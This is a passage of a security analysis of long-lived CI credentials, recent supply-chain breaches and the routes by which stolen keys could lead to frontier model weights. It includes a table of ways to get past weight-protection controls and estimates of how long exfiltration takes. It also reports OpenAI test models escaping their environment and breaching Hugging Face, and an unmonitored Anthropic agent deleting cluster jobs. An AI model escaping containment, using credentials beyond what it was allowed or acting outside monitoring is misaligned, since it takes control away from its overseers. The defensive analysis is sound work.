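Adoption is growing but uneven. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined how customers who use GitHub Actions logged in to the three largest clouds, mostly with data from September 2026:

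| Cloud | OIDC only | Both OIDC and long-lived keys | Long-lived keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

Some pipelines still used long-lived keys at 46% of the organisations on AWS, 78% on Google Cloud and 95% on Azure. On AWS, the share of organisations using only OIDC rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025.

Datadog's earlier *State of DevSecOps* (2025) found that 63% of organisations using AWS with GitHub Actions had adopted OIDC and 58% used long-lived keys. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% used both, and if every organisation used at least one, 37% used only keys. By September 2026, the share using only keys had fallen to 24%, while the share using both was almost unchanged at 22%. Organisations with only keys seem to be adopting OIDC about as fast as those with both are giving up their keys, although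 the two studies may not have covered the same customers.

These percentages count organisations, so a company with 500 modern pipelines and one old key appears in the middle column. Datadog also identified the methods from records of successful logins, which would not show an unused key that a team left active after moving its pipeline to OIDC. Some organisations in the "OIDC only" column may therefore still have working keys that a thief could use, like the four that Cloudflare thought were unused.

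Datadog's data on key age suggests that many old keys stay active. Among AWS user accounts with an active key, the share whose oldest key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. On Google Cloud, it rose from about 17% to 29%. Part of the rise could come from teams deleting newer keys as they adopt short-lived ones, which would raise these shares even if the number of old keys had not grown.

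### What a thief can do before a credential expires

An attacker who runs code inside a job can do whatever the job is allowed to do. If a release job can obtain a credential for publishing software, malware in that job can obtain it too and use it within seconds. Expiry limits how long a copied credential works outside the job, but it offers no protection while the job is running. In that time, the attacker can also set up longer-lasting access, as the wfx-loot script could.

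The TanStack attack, which led to the theft at Grafana Labs, succeeded even though TanStack's release pipeline held no long-lived publishing token. The pipeline used trusted publishing, an application of OIDC in which the package registry accepts a pipeline's identity in place of a stored token. According to GitLab's advisory, the attacker combined three known kinds of weakness to take the pipeline's identity token from the runner's memory, then used it to publish malware as if it came from TanStack. Each affected package received two malicious versions within minutes, so limiting the token's lifetime to a few hours would have made no difference.

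InfoQ (2026) reports a further criticism from developers that a compromised workflow can obtain publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository. A stolen token for a single package would have done less damage. TanStack had no internal alert for the attack and learned of it from outside researchers. It then restricted its release pipeline, removed unsafe workflow patterns and pinned the versions of the actions it calls.

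TanStack had no publishing token to revoke after the attack, so it had to close the route by which outsiders could influence the release job. Until a project does that, every new run can give the attacker a fresh credential, even if the last one expired quickly.

OIDC also helps only where the service supports it. McDaniel told SE Radio that adoption of credentials with set expiry dates is lagging because most systems have traditionally relied on a key that gives its holder standing access. Some services accept only such keys, while others support short-lived credentials but make stored keys easier to use. Microsoft's Azure creates long-lived keys by default for its Foundry AI service, and Datadog found that 97% of the organisations using Foundry had left that setting unchanged. Nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini had long-lived Gemini keys, compared with 17% for the equivalent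 keys on Amazon's Bedrock. Companies are therefore gaining stored keys from new services while they work to remove old ones.

For services that don't accept a pipeline's identity directly, a company can put a broker in between. The broker checks which pipeline made the request and issues a short-lived token with only the permissions that job needs. Grafana Labs built one for its GitHub applications after the May attack, and kept the code freeze on each repository until staff had reviewed that repository and moved it to the broker. A broker usually needs its own long-lived key to issue tokens. The company then has one key to guard and rotate instead of copies spread across hundreds of repositories, but anyone who steals that key can issue tokens for all those repositories.

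## What the evidence means for keys that protect model weights

Developers of frontier (the most capable) AI models rely on the same kinds of pipeline and many of the same tools as other software companies. They also have to protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars. Someone who copies the weights can avoid much of that cost and run the model without the developer's safeguards, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

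Most keys in a pipeline are unrelated to model weights. A key that stays valid after a botched rotation threatens the weights only if it gives access to a system that stores them or helps an attacker get into one.

### Which keys lead to the weights

| Key | Would a CI pipeline hold it? | What else a thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| Storage credential, which reads the files that contain the weights | Perhaps, if the pipeline tests or packages models | A network route to the store, and a way to decrypt the files |
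| Decryption key | Rarely | A copy of the encrypted weights |
| Model-hub token, which downloads models from a site such as Hugging Face | Often, at companies that publish or test models there | Weights stored on the hub, and permission to read private ones |
| Cluster access, which controls the machines that train or run models | Perhaps, if the pipeline starts jobs there | A machine with the weights loaded, and a way to send them out |
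| Deployment identity, which lets a pipeline install new software | Yes, if it updates live services | Permission to change software that runs beside the weights, and any approval the change requires |

Frontier developers don't publish lists of what their pipelines hold, so the middle column is a judgement based on how software companies usually work.

If a thief has copied both the encrypted weights and the decryption key, revoking the key won't stop the thief from decrypting the copy, even years later. A developer can prevent this by keeping the key in dedicated hardware that decrypts data on request but never releases the key. A thief then has to steal a login allowed to make such requests, and the developer can revoke that login.

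A deployment identity can be dangerous even if it expires within an hour, as it might under OIDC federation. A machine that runs a model usually has to keep the weights readable in memory. Someone who used the identity to install software on that machine could add a program that copies the weights, and the program would keep running after the pipeline's credential expired.

### Leaked keys that could query models

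An API key lets a program send questions to a model and receive the answers. The model stays on the developer's machines, so a thief with the key can use the model but can't download its weights.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, left such a key working for about two months after a warning. One of its employees had published the key in a settings file on GitHub. On 2 March 2025 an automated system at GitGuardian found it and emailed the employee. The key was still valid on 30 April, 59 days later, when a post by the security researcher Philippe Caturegli brought it back to GitGuardian's attention. It gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported, some of which appeared to have learned from SpaceX and Tesla data.

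GitGuardian spent several hours looking for a security contact at xAI. xAI took 12 hours to reply and asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through its bug bounty programme, but the key stopped working a few hours later. xAI had issued the key, so it could have cancelled it in March without consulting anyone, but the March warning had gone only to the employee who exposed the key. In July 2025 an employee of DOGE, a US government office, published another xAI key, which could query more than four dozen models, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

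Anthropic had a similar case in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for it exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key opened several models, including Mythos Preview, which was meant only for selected organisations. The contractors could use that model for roughly two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's summary of the company's own report, says Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Almost all of the exposure therefore came before the company knew. Anthropic reported that nobody had accessed any weights.

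### Tokens and code closer to the weights

In 2025 Wiz looked for leaked secrets at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. It searched places that ordinary scanners often skip, such as deleted copies of projects and employees' personal repositories. Wiz's *Exposure Report* excludes the few companies with no presence on GitHub. Almost two-thirds of the rest had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. This is a share of companies rather than keys, and Wiz doesn't report how long any of the keys stayed valid.

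One of the secrets Wiz reported was a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company Wiz did not name. The token may have exposed the models' weights, because a token that can read a private model on Hugging Face can normally download its files. Wiz does not report that anyone misused the token, and the models may have been small experiments rather than frontier models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies either failed to arrive or got no response.

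Hugging Face has had two breaches. After the 2024 breach of its Spaces service, it revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens that were among the exposed secrets, according to its *Space secrets leak disclosure*. SC Media reported that the company also stopped issuing organisation-wide tokens, to make activity easier to trace, and added a key management service for stored secrets.

In the second breach, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. A malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines. From there the models collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack shows how quickly stolen credentials can give access to the internal systems of a company that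 stores models, although it did not start with a leaked CI secret. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, but this does not establish whether the intruder read any private ones. The company was still assessing the effect on customers' data when it published the statement.

Mistral, a French AI developer, was hit by the TanStack attack of 11 May 2026, which also led to the theft at Grafana Labs. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device. Attackers published malicious versions of its software packages that night, then advertised about 450 stolen repositories for $25,000 or less. They described the 5 GB of code as programs for training, fine-tuning and delivering models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said the code was not from its core repositories and the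 attackers had not reached its research environments. When Mistral code went on sale again in September, the company denied a new breach. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code looked much like May's leak.

### Why OpenAI kept exposed certificates valid for weeks

Attacks on shared software exposed OpenAI's signing certificates twice in six weeks. These certificates, like HashiCorp's signing keys, are used to prove that software is genuine. They don't give access to storage, so a thief couldn't use one to download model weights directly, but could sign a convincing fake app to help steal an employee's login.

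The first attack altered Axios, a widely used programming library. The malicious version was available for three hours, and the first infection came 89 seconds after its release, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach*. An OpenAI workflow for signing Mac apps downloaded the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to the lack of a minimum age for new packages and to a workflow setting that referred to an action by a movable tag, the same weakness that exposed users of tj-actions.

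| | Axios attack | TanStack attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | 31 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Where the malware ran | A workflow that signs Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
| What it could reach | The certificate for Mac apps | Code repositories containing credentials and signing certificates |
| What OpenAI believes was stolen | Probably not the certificate | "Limited credential material" |
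| Date set for revoking the Mac certificate | 8 May, 38 days later | 12 June, 32 days later |

The TanStack attack began three days after OpenAI was due to revoke the certificate from the first incident, based on the start date in Tom's Hardware (2026). The version numbers in OpenAI's two notices suggest that the Mac certificate exposed in May was the replacement. OpenAI had been introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious package, but the two devices had not yet received them.

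OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company rotated all credentials in the affected repositories, found no misuse of them, and found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property. The statement doesn't give the number of credentials or how long the rotation took, so readers can't calculate what share of the credentials stayed valid.

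OpenAI, like HashiCorp after the CircleCI breach, delayed revoking the certificates to give users time to replace apps that macOS would otherwise block. In a thread on Apple's developer forum called *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, one user complained that a Mac had put OpenAI's Codex app in the bin. An Apple support engineer replied with a link to the Axios notice.

In the meantime, OpenAI could make the old certificate much less useful to a thief. By default, macOS also requires a new app to be notarised, meaning that Apple has checked that release. OpenAI arranged to block new notarisations under the old certificate, so macOS would stop a fake app unless the user deliberately bypassed the warning. OpenAI also said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

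The 32 and 38 days therefore gave users time to update. A developer that learned of a stolen storage key could revoke it without waiting for the public to update anything.

### No public case of frontier weights stolen with a CI secret

No public case up to early December 2026 shows anyone taking a frontier model's weights with a secret leaked from a CI pipeline. The closest case is the token Wiz found, but it was in a deleted copy of a project rather than a pipeline, and nobody is known to have used it.

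A developer might not notice a theft of model weights, or might keep it quiet. Criminals would probably try to sell the weights, as they tried to sell Mistral's code, and the sale would attract attention. A state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to tell anyone. The absence of a public case is therefore stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't.

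In distillation, a developer copies a model by training its own model on the other model's answers, which takes access to the model but not to its weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models this way since late 2024, using proxies, shared subscriptions and other routes to get access.

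### What a patient attacker could do

State hackers can keep a stolen key until it becomes useful. The attacker behind the tj-actions breach waited 95 days before using the SpotBugs maintainer's token, and an intelligence service could wait much longer. State hackers are also less likely to set off decoys and alerts than a criminal who tries every key within a day, because they can leave most keys unused. They may not even need to steal the keys themselves, because criminals sell what they collect. Mistral's code cost $25,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a model. Code for training and delivering models might also reveal where a developer stores its weights and which accounts can read them.

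Old access can also survive where a company doesn't think to check. CrowdSec, a security company, disclosed in September that someone had used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories from a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026).

A month after the November 2025 leak, AI service keys were among the least revoked, and Wiz found more than 200 still working. This is limited evidence about model weights, because many of those keys probably belonged to customers of OpenAI and Google, who can use their keys to query a model but not to download it. The finding matters more if model developers are as slow to replace their own keys, and the xAI case shows that at least one was.

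A single surviving key could be enough, but only if it leads to the weights. A company that replaces each of 5,000 stolen secrets with a 99.9% chance of success will almost certainly miss at least one. Suppose that k of those secrets lead to the weights, and that the company replaces them no more reliably than the rest:

Chance that at least one route survives = 1 − 0.999ᵏ

| Secrets that lead to the weights (k) | Chance that at least one survives |
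|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 39% |

The company may not know k, because a key that looks harmless on a list may give access to source code that contains more credentials, as happened to several of Codecov's customers. The value of k also tends to rise as a developer rents computers from more cloud providers, some with weaker security than others. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gives this as one reason weights are becoming harder to protect. Another reason it gives is that developers are making distillation harder, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

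RAND, a US research organisation, rates the protection of weights on a five-level scale. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop organised criminals. Level 4 covers routine operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

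Anthropic responded that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The rating nevertheless agrees with what Anthropic published in August. Anthropic's protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard.

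### What separates a valid key from the weights

A stolen CI key can stay valid for years without endangering the weights if it gives no access to them. Restricting access this way brings k close to zero in the calculation above. A developer can run the pipeline that releases a phone app under an identity with no permission to read model storage, and run the jobs that handle weights in a separate account with separate approvals.

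Anthropic introduced extra security for its more capable models under what it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic described these measures as protection against attackers other than states. Its August report lists ten controls on weights. Five of them bear directly on a stolen key, and the last two columns below are inferences from how such controls usually work:

| Control | Effect on a thief with a stolen key | How the thief might get past it |
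|---|---|---|
| Rules on network location | The cloud service rejects privileged requests from unapproved places | Run malware on a machine in an approved place |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | One person's credential is not enough | Steal two people's credentials |
| Hardware security keys | A copied password cannot complete a login | Steal a session after its owner has logged in |
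| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities | A copied session soon stops working | Act within the hour |
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Copying the weights takes longer | Copy slowly, or make the files smaller first |

Attackers have used two of these workarounds elsewhere. They used two engineers' tokens at LiteLLM in October and a stolen login session at CircleCI. The controls are stronger together, because a thief with two stolen tokens would still have to use them from an approved location and then move a very large file unnoticed.

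Outsiders have verified little of this. In the public version of the report, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't say which six. The company told reporters that it limits what it publishes so that attackers can't exploit the details. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves readers unable to judge how complete the controls are. According to ProtoThema, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI hired outside forensic specialists after both the Axios and TanStack attacks, but its statements contain only its own summary of the results.

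Outside testers with real access to a company's systems can find problems the company has missed. In early 2026, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The test found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. There appears to be no comparable public test of the controls on model weights. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, though his proposal concerns models' abilities and safety measures in general.

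Monitoring on sensitive machines can also have gaps that only an accident reveals. Anthropic described an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The monitoring did not cover that agent, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. An intruder who only read files might have left no visible sign, although other controls, such as the limits on outgoing data, might still have caught a large transfer.

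### Copying time against rotation time

Frontier developers do not publish the size of their models, so consider an invented one with a trillion numbers, each stored in two bytes. Its weights would fill 2 TB, about 400 times as much as the code offered for sale from Mistral. The time needed to copy them depends on how fast data can leave the developer's network:

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 TB |
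|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

Few of the recorded rotations would finish before an attacker had copied the weights at the faster speeds. Atlassian expired CircleCI's Bitbucket tokens 3 hours 35 minutes after it started, LiteLLM's March clean-up took three days, and the Ministry of Justice took about 28 days. To make copying take longer than 28 days, a developer would have to keep the total outgoing speed below about 6.6 megabits per second. An attacker who could run a program where the weights are stored might first round each weight to four bits. This would cut the file to a quarter of its size and somewhat reduce the model's quality, and the limit would have to fall to about 1.7 megabits per second to give the same 28 days. Anthropic's limit is not public.

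Rotation is only part of the time a thief has. A theft that depends on one stolen key succeeds if:

(time to reach the weights + time to copy them) < (time until the owner learns of the theft + time to revoke the key)

In several cases, owners took much longer to learn of the theft than to revoke the key. The contractors could reach Anthropic's restricted model for about two weeks, and the company needed 90 minutes to respond, so even an instant response would have shortened the exposure very little. For a key that leads to model weights, a developer may therefore gain more from an alarm on unusual copying than from faster key rotation.

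The rotation times also come from keys that don't protect model weights. The Ministry of Justice's 28 days was the time it took to rotate every secret on a shared platform. A developer that knew which stolen key opened its weights would revoke that one first, probably within minutes. The long times apply only if the developer doesn't know that the key was stolen, or doesn't realise that it gives access to the weights.

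An intruder who had created a new account, as Cloudflare's intruder did in 2023, could keep copying model weights after the developer had revoked every stolen secret. Cutting off the copying partway protects a model more than it protects source code, because a model usually doesn't work with a large part of its weights missing, while each stolen source file can be useful by itself.
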